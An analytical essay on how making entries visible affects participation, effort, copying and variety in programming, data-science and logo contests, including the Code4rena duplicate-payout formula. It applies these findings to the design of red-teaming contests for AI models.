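Each group had $1,000 in prizes per week. In the closed group, the top five competitors shared all of it, with $500 for the winner. In the open group, the top five shared half, with $250 for the winner, and the other half went to people whose code the leaders had used. Everyone who submitted a program listed the earlier submissions they had drawn on and estimated how much of their own program came from each. Boudreau and Lakhani added up the credit each contributor received from the five leaders and paid those with the highest totals. (They list these prizes as starting at $500, but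 the weekly total only comes to $1,000 if they started at $250.) Giving credit didn't reduce the leaders' own prizes.

### How they counted approaches

Three computer scientists with PhDs read all 654 submissions and found that competitors had built them from ten basic techniques. One technique compared strings letter by letter, another counted how often short chunks appeared, and a third used a processor feature to handle up to 16 characters at once. The three scientists recorded which techniques each submission used, and counted two submissions as the same approach only if they used exactly the same techniques.

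Boudreau and Lakhani report that competitors used 56 of the 1,024 possible codes. Lakhani and colleagues had earlier counted 89 in the same 654 submissions. The number of approaches evidently depends on how finely the coders distinguished between them, and anyone sorting attacks on AI models into technique families would have the same difficulty.

The coding also counts a small addition as a new approach. Someone who copied a rival's program and added one technique was recorded as having a new approach, while someone who wrote a very different program using the same techniques was not. This probably inflates the number of approaches counted in the open group, where people could add to each other's work.

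### What each group produced

The scores below are competitors' final scores, scaled so that the best score in the whole experiment is 100. Active participants are those who submitted at least one program.

| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active participants | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Submissions per active participant | 6.9 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
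| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score that the top tenth reached | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Concentration index | 0.099 | Not given | 0.149 |

The open group had 28% fewer active participants than the closed group, 69% fewer submissions and 30% fewer approaches, but its best score was 41% higher. These percentages come from the table, because some of those in Boudreau and Lakhani's text don't match their counts. For example, they give the drop from 27 approaches in the closed group to 19 in the open group as 42%, which is the percentage increase from 19 to 27.

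Harvard Medical School needed one fast and accurate program, so the open group clearly served its purposes better. The closed group would have given an organiser a longer list of different ways to tackle the problem. Red-teaming organisers usually want something closer to that list, but they may also want to know the most serious thing an attacker could achieve with a model. The best score is a better guide to that than the length of the list.

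The open group's leaders seem to have built on one another's work. Of its 33 active participants, 30 opened other people's code, and they looked at 34 submissions each on average, mostly in the first week. Their scores tended to climb together, close to the leading score, while scores in the closed group went up and down with little pattern. Lakhani said in a talk that the overall winner came from the open group and that the next five solutions were derivative, according to Joho the Blog's live notes, *Karim Lakhani on disclosure policies and innovation* (2014).

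Openness helped the ordinary competitor much less than it helped the leaders. *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2013), an early version of the study, reports that openness raised average performance. The mean may well have risen, given how high the leaders scored, but the median was slightly lower in the open group than in the closed one. Half the open group finished with 11 points or fewer, even though anyone in it could have submitted a copy of the leading program. These competitors either chose not to copy, couldn't use what they saw, or had stopped working before the best code appeared.

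### Was the open group's search narrower?

Counting approaches gives the same weight to one used in a hundred submissions as to one tried once. Boudreau and Lakhani also calculated the Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration, by squaring each approach's share of a group's submissions and adding up the squares. The index is 0.25 if a group spreads its submissions evenly over four approaches (4 × 0.25²), 0.52 if one approach takes 70% and the other three take 10% each (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²), and 1 if every submission uses the same approach.

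Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally popular approaches that would be just as concentrated. That number is about ten for the closed group (index 0.099) and about seven for the open group (0.149). The closed group tried 27 approaches and the open group tried 19, so both put most of their effort into far fewer approaches than they tried, and the open group's effort was more concentrated.

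The closed group made more than three times as many submissions as the open group, which makes both their totals and their rates per submission unfair comparisons. The open group produced 0.19 approaches per submission and the closed group 0.08, but this ratio falls as any group keeps working, because later submissions increasingly repeat what someone has already tried. The closed group would therefore have had the lower ratio even if both groups had searched in the same way. The totals, 27 approaches for the closed group and 19 for the open group, favor the closed group because it had more chances to find something new.

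A fair comparison would draw 99 of the closed group's 319 submissions at random, count the approaches among them, repeat this many times, and set the average against the open group's 19. Ecologists, who call this rarefaction, use it to compare species counts from samples of different sizes. If k of the 319 submissions used an approach, the approach appears in the sample with probability

1 − C(319 − k, 99) / C(319, 99),

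where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. That is 31% for an approach that appeared once and 85% for one that appeared five times. The average for the sample is the sum of these probabilities over all 27 approaches.

The calculation requires the number of submissions that used each approach, but Boudreau and Lakhani give only the totals and the index. Two invented cases show how much the result could vary with those missing numbers. In the first, four approaches account for 44 submissions each, seven for about 18 each, and the other 16 for one each. In the second, four account for 48 or 49 each, and the other 23 for five or six each. Both cases match the real closed group, with 319 submissions, 27 approaches and an index of 0.099, but a sample of 99 submissions would contain about 16 approaches in the first case and 24 in the second. With equal numbers of submissions,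 the closed group could therefore have been either less or more varied than the open group.

Many approaches seem to have been rare, as in the first case. The three groups' counts add up to 71, but there were only 56 different approaches in the whole experiment, so at least 41 of them appeared in just one group. No single group, whatever its rules, found even half of the 56.

The concentration index allows one comparison at equal numbers. With a small correction for sample size, (n × index − 1) / (n − 1), where n is the number of submissions, it gives the probability that two different submissions drawn at random from a group used the same approach. This probability is 9.6% in the closed group and 14.0% in the open group, so the open group's submissions were more concentrated on the same approaches, even allowing for how few there were. But this figure depends mostly on the popular approaches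 and is almost unaffected by the rare ones, which matter most to an organiser interested in coverage.

Sampling people would be better than sampling submissions, because one person's successive submissions tend to resemble each other. The two groups produced nearly the same number of approaches per active participant, 0.59 in the closed group and 0.58 in the open group. Boudreau and Lakhani read this as a sign of convergence, since the open group's 33 active participants, if working independently, should overlap less than the closed group's 46 and so produce more approaches per person. This is reasonable, but the open group's participants also submitted less than half as often, which would lower their figure. Boudreau and Lakhani accept that they can't entirely rule out lower effort as the cause of the narrower search.

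They also report that every submission in the open group used an approach of above-average potential. But they ranked each approach's potential by the best score anyone in the experiment reached with it, and the open group reached the highest scores by refining its favourite approaches. So an approach may have looked promising partly because the open group had worked on it.

Whether to adjust for effort depends on the question. Testing whether reading rivals' code narrows people's ideas requires comparing equal amounts of work. An organiser choosing between two sets of rules should look first at the unadjusted totals, because they reflect the whole effect of each set, including any fall in participation.

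### One trial of each rule

Boudreau and Lakhani split their 733 people into three large contests rather than many small ones because they wanted to see how many people would join in under each rule, as well as what those people did afterwards. This meant each rule had a single trial, and in *Innovation Experiments* (2015) they acknowledge that the design limited their options for replication.

This matters most for the best score, which one competitor sets. In the open group, everyone else's score could also depend on that competitor's work. A strong program that appeared early by luck might have raised the whole group's scores, and in another run the group might have built on a worse one. Matching the groups by skill makes them similar at the start but can't prevent this.

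Boudreau and Lakhani reply that the results fit their predictions, that no single person obviously distorts them, and that the mixed group falls between the other two. It does so on participants, submissions, approaches and best score. But even if the rules had no effect, a third group would land in the middle one time in three on any given measure, and these measures tend to move together because more people make more submissions. On median score, the mixed group was well above both others. Better evidence comes from the same talk by Lakhani, who said that the mixed group's scores rose sharply in the second week, once its members could read each other's code. The same people worked under both rules in that comparison, although they would presumably have improved somewhat anyway.

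About 19% of the closed group submitted something, against 14% of the open group. On a simple test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 11% of the time. Boudreau and Lakhani find a more precise difference when they adjust for skill and other characteristics, so open entries may well have reduced participation, but the raw counts don't establish that.

Submissions fell much further, by 57% per active participant, but they are a poor measure of effort here. Closed competitors had to submit to learn how good an idea was, while open competitors could often find out by reading someone else's code and score. Open competitors also had a reason to delay, since submitting meant publishing. One of them admitted to holding work back until the end, and won the second week. Hours worked are a more direct measure of effort, and active participants in the open group reported an average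 of 10.0, 29% fewer than the 14.1 in the closed group, though only 60% of people answered the survey.

Even if the drop in effort was real, it might have had little to do with copying, because the open group's top prizes were half the size of the closed group's. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new research, raises this objection and adds that only people who could see others' code could earn credit for contributing to it. The two groups therefore differed in visibility, the size of the top prizes and what the prizes rewarded. A third group, with open code and the closed group's prizes, would have helped to separate the effects of these differences. Because the experiment tested them together, an organiser who displayed every attempt but left the prizes unchanged might get a different result.

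The same reviewer notes that openness should discourage strong competitors but encourage weak ones, who can borrow from the leaders at the last moment. The reviewer is surprised at how little borrowing there was. Boudreau and Lakhani describe reuse as widespread, but their evidence is mostly about how often people opened each other's code, not how often they used it. TopCoder calls itself a place to compete, and its members may have felt that copying was beneath them even when the rules allowed it.

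### Beyond this contest

Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that openness gives better results at lower cost. They think that result was particular to their setting, and expect only the trade-offs to carry over to others. Openness makes reuse easier but weakens incentives, and it steers people towards what already works. They suggest open rules for problems where people already know the best general approach, and closed rules where a wide range of experiments is valuable. In *Innovation Experiments* they say that openness suits a problem with a single peak, or best solution, while independent search suits one with many separate peaks.

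By that reasoning, closed rules suit a red-teaming contest that aims for coverage. The gene problem also made it unusually easy to build on others' work, because every program received a precise score. Anyone could see which code was worth improving and whether a change had helped. Red-teamers who see only refusals don't have that information, and might gain less from openness.

When an audience member asked Lakhani whether the results would apply elsewhere, he conceded that TopCoder attracts an elite group who are used to competing, but argued that rankings are everywhere, even in Wikipedia and open-source software. Red-teaming contests are closer to TopCoder than to Wikipedia or open-source software because they have leaderboards and cash prizes.

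Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment. The research index RePEc lists 28 works that cite it, and none has a title indicating a replication, although the list is incomplete. The closest study is *The Impact of Visibility in Innovation Tournaments* (Wooten and Ulrich, 2015), which used eight week-long logo contests on two design websites. The contests formed four closely matched pairs, such as one for a barbecue sauce and one for a salsa. In one contest of each pair, designers could see all the entries, and in the other they could see only their own. Altogether, 224 designers submitted 665 logos, and panels of potential customers rated them.

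Early in the visible contests, entries were more similar to each other, as on TopCoder. Their quality also varied less, which Wooten and Ulrich count as a drawback because a contest that needs only one excellent entry benefits from a wide spread. Designers who entered only once did better when they could see a strong earlier entry. But among those who entered repeatedly, designers whose earlier work was good improved more when they couldn't see their rivals' work.

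Wooten and Ulrich found that contests with visible entries attracted more designers, the opposite of TopCoder's result. They had expected this, reasoning that existing entries make it easier to get started. Their evidence is weaker in one respect, because designers chose which contests to enter and the visible ones may have appealed to a different kind of person. But both contests in each pair offered the same prize, so the halved prizes are a plausible reason for the lower turnout in TopCoder's open group.

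## What happens over time in contests and projects where the work is open?

The TopCoder experiment tested each set of rules once, for two weeks. A much longer record of open competition comes from MathWorks, the company behind the programming language MATLAB, which ran 19 week-long programming contests between 1998 and 2012. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analysed all 47,967 entries.

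Each contest set a puzzle too hard for any program to solve perfectly in the time allowed, so entries could always be improved. Scores depended mainly on how good a program's answers were and how fast it ran. Once the website had scored an entry, everyone could read its code, score and author's username. Contestants could enter as often as they liked, and they could submit a rival's whole program with one line changed. They competed more for reputation than money, since the prizes were things like T-shirts.

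### How much people copied

Miu and colleagues measured how similar two entries were by counting the lines they had in common:

similarity = 2 × lines in common / (lines in first entry + lines in second entry)

Two 100-line programs that share 90 lines score 0.9. If someone copies a whole 100-line program and adds 50 lines, the new version scores 0.8 against the original. Entries with nothing in common score 0.

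Half of all entries scored above 0.9 for similarity to the program that was leading when they arrived. Only 3.8% had at least 50% new lines. Little of this similarity comes from the programming language, because entries from the same contest shared 200 lines on average and entries from different contests shared eight. The later contests began with a period when contestants could see only their own entries, and most pairs of entries from that period had almost nothing in common.

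The measure ignores the order of the lines and treats two lines as the same only if they match exactly, apart from spaces and capitals. Someone who copied a program and renamed all its variables would therefore look original. A competitor who doubled a program's speed by changing one line would look like a copier. The problem would be worse for a red-teaming organiser who compared the wording of attacks this way, because a competitor can reword an attack completely without changing the idea.

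### Tweaks and leaps

Entries that improved on the leading program were of two fairly distinct kinds, which Miu and colleagues call "tweaks" (small changes to the leader) and "leaps" (large departures from it). About 6% of all entries took the lead, and among those there were 16 tweaks for every leap. The average successful leap improved the score by 0.0033, on a scale adjusted to make contests comparable, while the average successful tweak improved it by 0.0003. By these figures, leaps made up about 6% of the changes of lead but about 40% of the total improvement.

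Among all entries, successful or not, there were only two or three tweaks per leap. A tweak was therefore five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead. But a successful leap gained about 11 times as much as a successful tweak, so the average leap, counting failures, raised the leading score somewhat more than the average tweak. A contestant who wanted to take the lead was right to tweak, even if the group might have gained from more leaps.

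I would not lean on that calculation too hard.

Leaps take longer to write than tweaks, and a few very large gains pull up their average. Successful leaps also became rare after the first day or two, so many of them probably came when any good idea could gain a lot.

Leaps became rarer partly because the first rough version of a new idea had to beat a program that dozens of people had polished. Miu and colleagues warn that groups neglect ideas that don't take the lead immediately, and can end up refining an inferior approach. This pressure should be weaker in a red-teaming contest that pays for every break, because a clumsy new attack counts as much as a polished old one.

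### Less variety, from more people

Miu and colleagues tracked diversity by dividing each contest's entries into 100 consecutive batches and counting the different lines of code in each. Their estimate implies that diversity fell by about 14% with each further tenth of a contest's entries, or by roughly three-quarters between the first tenth and the last.

The decline was uneven. Contestants gathered around one solution, refined it for a while, and then moved together to another. In a 2007 contest based on peg solitaire, they went through three distinct groups of solutions. In a 2009 contest called Colour Bridge, they returned to an idea they had abandoned, which they could do because the old entries were still on display.

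As the programs became more alike, they also combined more people's work. The average entry contained lines that had first appeared in 49 different entries. Most contestants took code directly from five or fewer, but the people they copied from had copied from others. Successful entries combined the work of 19 contestants on average.

Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*, studied which of the 1,964 contestants drove the improvement. They describe three loose groups: "incurable mavericks", who always submitted programs unlike the leader's; "extreme conservatives", who always submitted near-copies of the leader's program; and "occasional mavericks", who did both. The occasional mavericks were the most likely to take the lead, and people in the other two groups rarely did.

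Some of this may reflect effort, since contestants who took the lead at least once submitted ten times as many entries as the rest, on average, and someone who enters many times has more chances to show a mixture of styles. The statistical model behind the finding doesn't adjust for the number of entries. Taking the lead is also a poor measure of success in a contest that aims for coverage. A maverick whose program came 40th had still tried something that nobody else was trying, and in a red-teaming contest that person might find a separate weakness.

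Reputation also affected what people copied. Entries by contestants who had ever led were more influential than equally good entries by people who never had, even when the contestant had led only in a different contest. An organiser could avoid this by showing attempts without names.

### How sharing works on Kaggle

MathWorks published every entry automatically, whereas Kaggle lets competitors choose whether to publish theirs. In most Kaggle contests, competitors make predictions, such as where in Chicago mosquitoes will test positive for West Nile virus. During the contest, a public leaderboard shows each submission's score on part of the hidden data, and the final ranking uses the rest.

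Since 2015, Kaggle competitors have been able to publish notebooks, pages of code that run on Kaggle's computers. According to *Building Community Knowledge In Online Competitions* (Cheng and Zachry, 2020), anyone may modify another person's notebook and submit it as their own solution. Each contest also has a forum for questions, ideas and explanations. Users vote for notebooks and posts they like, and Kaggle awards medals to the popular ones, so people who give away an advantage can gain some reputation in return.

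Kaggle bans private sharing between teams, and HeroX reproduces that ban in the rules of one contest. The ban also pushes people towards publishing. *On the Relation between Code Quality and Machine Learning Performance* (2026) reports that Kaggle had 8 million public notebooks by January 2026, and could link 414,129 of them to a contest submission.

Few competitors publish anything during a given contest. Tausczik and Wang (2017), in *To Share, or Not to Share?*, studied 25 Kaggle contests from 2015 and 2016 and found that 10% of participants shared code. Competitors who were doing well shared the most, except for those at the very top. Cheng and Zachry interviewed 14 competitors and found that experts tended to share only abstract material that beginners couldn't use. A newcomer to a Kaggle contest therefore sees only some of the other competitors' work, and probably not the best of it.

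### Copying and scores on Kaggle

Copying is less common among public notebooks than it was in the MATLAB contests. *TraceML* (2026) examined the histories of 4,465 notebooks and found that 8.2% began as declared copies of other notebooks. Almost a quarter had at least one version with code nearly identical to someone else's, and that code often seems to have come from a shared starting template.

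These figures leave out anyone who copied a public notebook, worked on it privately and submitted the result. Tausczik and Wang could not measure such use because Kaggle's data didn't record who had viewed shared code or what most people had submitted. But such copying was common enough to cause some friction. One user understood why people would be frustrated when "script chasers", who submitted shared code unchanged, overtook them.

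Public notebooks seem to give newcomers a slightly better start. In *Does Exposure to Shared Solutions Lead to Better Outcomes?*, Hou, Chen and Gu (2021) compared days within the same contest and found that teams' first submissions scored higher when more notebooks were available, with weaker teams gaining the most. The overall effect was small and statistically weak. Doubling the number of notebooks was associated with an improvement of about 0.07 standard deviations, well within ordinary day-to-day variation.

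Hou and colleagues report that sharing has both benefits and drawbacks for the best score in a contest. A strong notebook saves good teams from rebuilding the basics, but it may also draw them away from ideas they would have pursued independently. Tausczik and Wang found no sign that the best score improved more in contests with more sharing. Their comparison could easily have missed a real effect, because it covered few contests and the best score typically improved by only 0.3% after the halfway point.

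What people share matters as well as how much. *Winning by Learning?*, a study of crowdsourcing contests, found that shared knowledge helped contestants only when it was high quality or easy to build on. A red-teaming website showing hundreds of thousands of unsorted failures might meet neither condition.

### Variety on Kaggle

None of these studies compares the approaches people tried before and after a strong notebook appeared, which would be the most direct way to find out whether it narrows the search. Several do address the question indirectly.

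Tausczik and Wang looked at which notebooks competitors chose to modify. Competitors were more likely to build on code that resembled what others had shared in earlier contests, and less likely to build on unusual code. They also favoured notebooks with many votes. Unlike with the MATLAB contestants, the author's standing had no measurable effect on their choices. If red-teamers behaved the same way, an odd but promising attack could be visible to everyone without anyone developing it.

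*Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) found that the variety of software packages in public notebooks increased year by year. This is consistent with the MATLAB result, because programmers outside Kaggle keep inventing new tools. Variety can therefore grow across the site over a decade while the people in each contest still converge over a few weeks.

Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, separated the wording of code from the approach behind it in 61,565 public submissions to 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026. One measure compared the words and symbols in each program. The other used an AI model trained to place programs close together if they do similar things. When Burtch checked the measures on artificial programs, changing the variable names moved programs apart on the first measure but barely on the second, as intended.

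After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, submissions to the same contest became more alike in wording, but Burtch found no significant change in the variety of approaches. The clearest convergence was in the choice of "seed", a number that programs using randomness often set so that others can reproduce the results. Which number they choose hardly matters, but by May 2026 almost 92% of the submissions that set a seed had used 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Using 42 also became more common in open-source machine-learning projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, where its share passed 70% in early 2026.

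Burtch was studying AI assistants, not visibility, and removed declared copies and near-duplicates before measuring anything. Copying would have been most obvious in those submissions, so the stable variety of approaches among the rest can't show that public notebooks are harmless. In the MATLAB contests, Miu and colleagues measured only the wording of entries, not their approach, so some of the lost diversity may have been superficial. But when half the entries are more than 90% the same as the leading program, most of them must share its approach too.

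Burtch also found that in contests where the public submissions were more alike, other teams' scores tended to fall further between the public leaderboard and the final ranking, which suggests that those teams had fitted their programs too closely to the public part of the data. Severe falls, in which many teams seem to have overlooked the same problem, were about twice as common in the most uniform contests, but a typical uniform contest did no worse than a typical varied one. This is compatible with *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covered more than a hundred Kaggle contests and found little evidence of serious overfitting overall.

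### When openness widened research

Scientists have sometimes explored more widely after gaining access to each other's work. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the rights to certain genetically engineered mice and imposed restrictive terms on academic researchers who wanted to use them. Late in the decade, DuPont's agreements with the US National Institutes of Health made access much easier. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared later research on these mice with research on other engineered mice that the agreements didn't cover. Easier access brought in new researchers and led to more varied research, and it did not reduce the number of new kinds of engineered mice that scientists created.

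The agreements gave scientists more freedom to use mice they could already read about. Scientists can use a mouse to answer many questions, whereas a winning program or a working jailbreak is already an answer to one. Scientists also get little credit for repeating a published result, while a competitor who copies a break may earn full points. The closest equivalent in red teaming may be to give everyone the same software for building and testing attacks, which could widen the search without showing anyone a finished attack.

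Results from contests for creative ideas are less encouraging. In *Constraining Ideas*, Hofstetter, Dahl and colleagues (2021) found that seeing other people's ideas made contestants' own ideas less creative. This could happen even in a contest that paid nothing for copies, because seeing others' ideas affects what people think of as well as what they choose to submit. But creativity is partly a matter of taste, and a red-teamer with an unoriginal idea can still find an unreported weakness.

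### Which findings are causal?

Hofstetter and colleagues used experiments, so their evidence supports a causal claim about seeing others' ideas. The mouse study supports a causal claim about access to research tools if research on the two groups of mice would otherwise have developed in parallel.

Contestants in the MATLAB contests almost certainly copied, since two people would hardly write hundreds of identical lines by chance, and they could copy only because they could see each other's code. How much of the fall in diversity came from openness is less certain, because no closed version ran alongside the contests. Some decline would probably have happened anyway, since programmers working alone also settle on one program and then refine it. But they would have settled on different programs, so a closed contest with more than a hundred people would presumably have stayed more varied. The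 period of hidden entries can't stand in for a closed contest, because it always came first, when contestants had had little time to converge.

The Kaggle findings are all associations. People who share code may do better because they are more committed, and contests that attract many notebooks may also attract stronger teams. Hou and colleagues remove the second problem by comparing each contest only with itself. But competitors also learn from the forums and their own mistakes as a contest goes on, and adjusting for the date and the number of forum posts may not fully account for that learning.

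## Do competitors try less, or hold back, when rivals can copy them?

When a competitor posts a useful step towards an attack, rivals can use it without spending the time it took to find. Competitors who expect this may stay out, wait for someone else to do the hard part, or hold back their best work until the last moment. This doesn't always happen. People submitted tens of thousands of programs to the MathWorks contests, where anyone could copy them, but they were competing for T-shirts rather than large prizes.

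Suppose a contest pays $1,000 to whoever has the best attack when it closes. Developing a good one takes $200 worth of a competitor's time and succeeds 40% of the time. If rivals can't see the attack, the competitor gains an average of 0.4 × $1,000 − $200, or $200. If rivals can see it, and there is a 60% chance that one of them improves on it and takes the prize, the average result is 0.4 × 0.4 × $1,000 − $200, a loss of $40. The competitor would do better to stay out whenever the chance of being overtaken is above 50%.

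Waiting looks much better. A rival who spends nothing until a good attack appears, and then spends $50 improving it, has an expected profit of 0.4 × (0.6 × $1,000 − $50), or $220, if someone else goes first. If the chance of being overtaken is only 30%, going first is worth $80 and waiting is worth $100, so the work is worth doing but each competitor would still rather someone else did it.

A competitor could also do the work and hide the result until the final hour, as one of TopCoder's winners did. If hiding it cuts the chance of being overtaken to 5%, the work is worth $180, almost as much as when attempts are secret. The organiser still gets the attack, but too late for anyone to build on it.

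If a site like the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena displayed only submissions, red-teamers could hold back by testing attacks in private and submitting them late. If it displayed every chat, they could hold back only by delaying their tests, because they usually have to try an attack on the organiser's model to find out whether it works.

Open entries may also have discouraged some people from taking part on TopCoder, and losing even a few competitors can reduce coverage. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which more than 500 people attacked AI agents protected by various defences. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that the researchers analysed closely. Only three people attempted all 29, and the best of them succeeded on about three-quarters.

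### When hiding success makes people try harder

Visibility can affect effort even if nobody copies, because other people's results are evidence about whether a task is possible. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2017), in *Contests for Experimentation*, study contests in which nobody knows at the start whether success is possible. The organiser wants one success and decides how to divide the prize and what to announce. A public contest announces each success at once, a hidden contest announces nothing until the end, and neither reveals how anyone succeeded.

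Halac and colleagues prove that sharing the prize and hiding successes can together improve on a public contest in which the first person to succeed takes the whole prize. Neither change helps by itself, because sharing the prize makes success worth less and hiding successes makes people fear that they have already lost.

Adding numbers to their two-period example shows why. Two competitors are after a $1,000 prize for breaking a model, which has a 50% chance of being breakable. If it is, a day's work has a 60% chance of finding the break. Each day's work costs $90.

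In the public winner-takes-all contest, both competitors work on the first day. If both fail, each knows about both failures, and the probability that the model is breakable drops to (0.5 × 0.4²) / (0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5), or 13.8%. A second day's work is then worth at most 0.138 × 0.6 × $1,000, or $83, which is less than it costs, so both give up.

In the hidden contest with equal shares, a competitor who fails on the first day knows only about their own failure, and puts the probability that the model is breakable at (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5), or 28.6%. If it is breakable, the rival has an 84% chance of breaking it over the two days. A success brings $500 if the rival also succeeds and $1,000 if not, an average of $580. The second day's work is worth 0.286 × 0.6 × $580, or about $99, so both carry on. Their second day raises the chance that someone breaks a breakable model from 84% to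 97%.

Hiding results without sharing the prize wouldn't work. A competitor could then win on the second day only if the rival had failed on the first, so they would have to plan as if the rival had failed, even without seeing the result. The second day's work would be worth just $48. Sharing the prize in a public contest wouldn't help either, because both competitors would still know that both had failed.

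If everyone is sure that a break exists, the public winner-takes-all contest is best. Competitors broke every model in the 2025 agent contest, so they would seldom doubt that a model has some weakness, but they may well doubt that a particular strong model can be made to do a particular forbidden thing. A public record of 100,000 failed attempts to make that model do it would save people from repeating them, but would also give them a reason to work on something else. Freysa's players had a reason to keep trying because each failure increased the prize.

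The model fits red teaming imperfectly, because an organiser who wants coverage wants many different successes. In *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2026) ask instead which rules produce the most total effort. In their best design, the organiser withholds feedback during an early phase, then announces each success immediately. The prize works like a raffle in which people who succeed early get more tickets.

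### What live scores do to effort

A live leaderboard can discourage people who are behind, or show them how much more they need to do. Lemus and Marshall (2021), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, tested its effect in 44 contests on Kaggle. They recruited 220 students at the University of Illinois and put five in each contest. The students had ten days to estimate the values of a mathematical function, and the most accurate won a $50 gift card. Half of the contests, chosen at random, had a live leaderboard.

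The contests without a leaderboard received 31.6 fewer submissions on average than those with one. The average across all 44 contests was 23.6, which implies about 8 submissions without a leaderboard and 39 with one. The best score was also lower without a leaderboard, by about 30% of the overall average. Turnout was similar, at 3.2 of the five students without a leaderboard and 3.5 with one.

Rivalry may not explain all of that gap. Lemus and Marshall write that the contests without a leaderboard "did not provide feedback to players". If those students couldn't see even their own scores, they had little reason to submit a second time.

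Their other estimate is much smaller. They fitted a model of when people quit to data from 57 large Kaggle contests. They used it to predict that submissions would fall by 21% and the best score by 1.7% if competitors could see only their own scores. In about a fifth of the contests, the best score would have been higher without the leaderboard.

The average also combines different responses from strong and weak competitors. After a submission noticeably raised the top score, the number of submissions in the contest fell by about 2%, but teams that went on to finish in the top ten submitted more. *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill Levels in Rank-Order Tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2016) found a similar split in 755 software contests, where most people did worse when they faced more rivals but the most skilled did better.

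Lemus and Marshall looked for signs that leaders were saving big improvements for the end and found none. Submissions that raised the top score arrived at a steady rate. But a Kaggle leaderboard shows rivals only a score, not the code behind it, and competitors have to submit to learn how well they have done. They had a good reason to submit early and gave little away by doing so. They would have given away more if rivals could read every submission.

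Gross (2017), in *Performance Feedback in Competitive Product Development*, studied 4,294 logo contests on a commercial website, where the average prize was $295. Designers could see all the competing entries. Sponsors could rate entries from one to five stars, and designers saw their own ratings and the overall spread of ratings, but not which rival's design had received which. The site enforced copyright, so designers could not legally copy a rival's logo.

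Ratings seem to have discouraged designers from entering. A sponsor who rated every design typically attracted about 14 fewer designers than one who rated none, and about 70% of designers whose first rating was a single star entered nothing more. But ratings also improved the work of those who stayed. Among designers whose first entry earned one star, 51% of those who saw the rating before entering again did better the second time, compared with 26% of those who didn't.

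Gross then simulated contests with three designers each. Rating every entry produced 5.5 times as many five-star designs as rating none. Private ratings, which let designers see only their own results, produced even more, because designers could improve without finding out how far behind they were. This conflicts with Lemus and Marshall's model, in which seeing rivals' scores raises effort. Both results are predictions from fitted models of different kinds of work, so neither settles whether a red-teaming organiser should show rivals' scores. Most of the gain in Gross's simulations came from designers learning how to improve, and an organiser can help competitors learn by giving them detailed scores on their own attempts.

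A strong rival can also push people towards new ideas. Gross (2018) found in *Creativity Under Fire* that as competition grew, designers tried original ideas instead of adjusting their earlier work, but when competition became heavy, they stopped putting in effort altogether.

### What the organiser pays for

If an organiser pays only for the first successful attack of each kind, competitors earn nothing by copying it. But they can still finish someone else's attack that nearly succeeded. If an attack needs five improvements, whoever adds the fifth would take the whole prize, even if other people found the first four. Competitors would therefore want to hide their partial progress, but that progress is what makes failed attempts useful to see.

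Paying for every break, as Gray Swan did in the 2025 agent contest, removes that race. But if attempts were visible, paying this way would let copiers climb the rankings and push the original competitor down.

In TopCoder's open group, people instead earned money when the leaders reused their code. This rule rewards partial progress directly, but it relies on borrowers to name their sources. That might be difficult for red-teamers, because someone who reads 200 failed attempts before writing a successful one may not know which helped. Friends could also agree to credit each other.

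An organiser can also use progress prizes to pay competitors to publish their methods. The Netflix Prize offered $1 million for making the company's film recommendations 10% more accurate. During the contest, Netflix also offered $50,000 progress prizes to leading teams, which had to publish a description of their methods. The Vesuvius Challenge, a contest to read carbonised scrolls from Herculaneum using X-ray scans, has paid smaller prizes for progress and required winners to release their code.

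An organiser who wants attacks published early would have to pay competitors at least what they expect to lose by publishing. In the $1,000 example, someone with a working attack can expect $950 by hiding it until the final hour and $400 by publishing it now, so the payment would have to be at least $550, more than half the main prize. The payment could be smaller if rivals were unlikely to overtake the competitor, but then the rivals would probably also gain less from reading the attack.

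Some evidence supports awarding prizes before a contest ends. Lemus and Marshall (2025), in *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, report that prizes which depend on how a contest unfolds can significantly improve its results, both in a model and in a randomised trial. Competitors can also learn from an intermediate prize that somebody has reached that stage. Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, show that an organiser can use such prizes to control what competitors know about progress in the contest.

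### Reduced pay for duplicates

Smart contracts are programs that control money on a blockchain, and several companies run contests to find flaws in them. Under the last formula published by Code4rena, one of the best known, a flaw paid less the more people reported it. The company has since announced that it is closing, according to AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena's 'wardens'*.

According to Code4rena's *Awarding*, if n people report the same high-risk flaw, each receives this many shares of the prize pool:

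10 × 0.85^(n − 1) / n

A medium-risk flaw starts from 3 shares instead of 10. The person whose report goes into the published audit gets a 30% bonus.

| People reporting the flaw | Shares for each | Shares for the one with the bonus | Total before the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 5.53 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 3.13 | 7.23 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 1.36 | 5.22 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 2.32 |

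In one of Code4rena's sample calculations, the only person to find a high-risk flaw earns about $4,800, while 19 people reported another flaw and those with full credit earn about $17 each. The company also set aside 10% of the prize pool for whoever found the most flaws that few others had reported, and another 10% for whoever found the most valid flaws overall.

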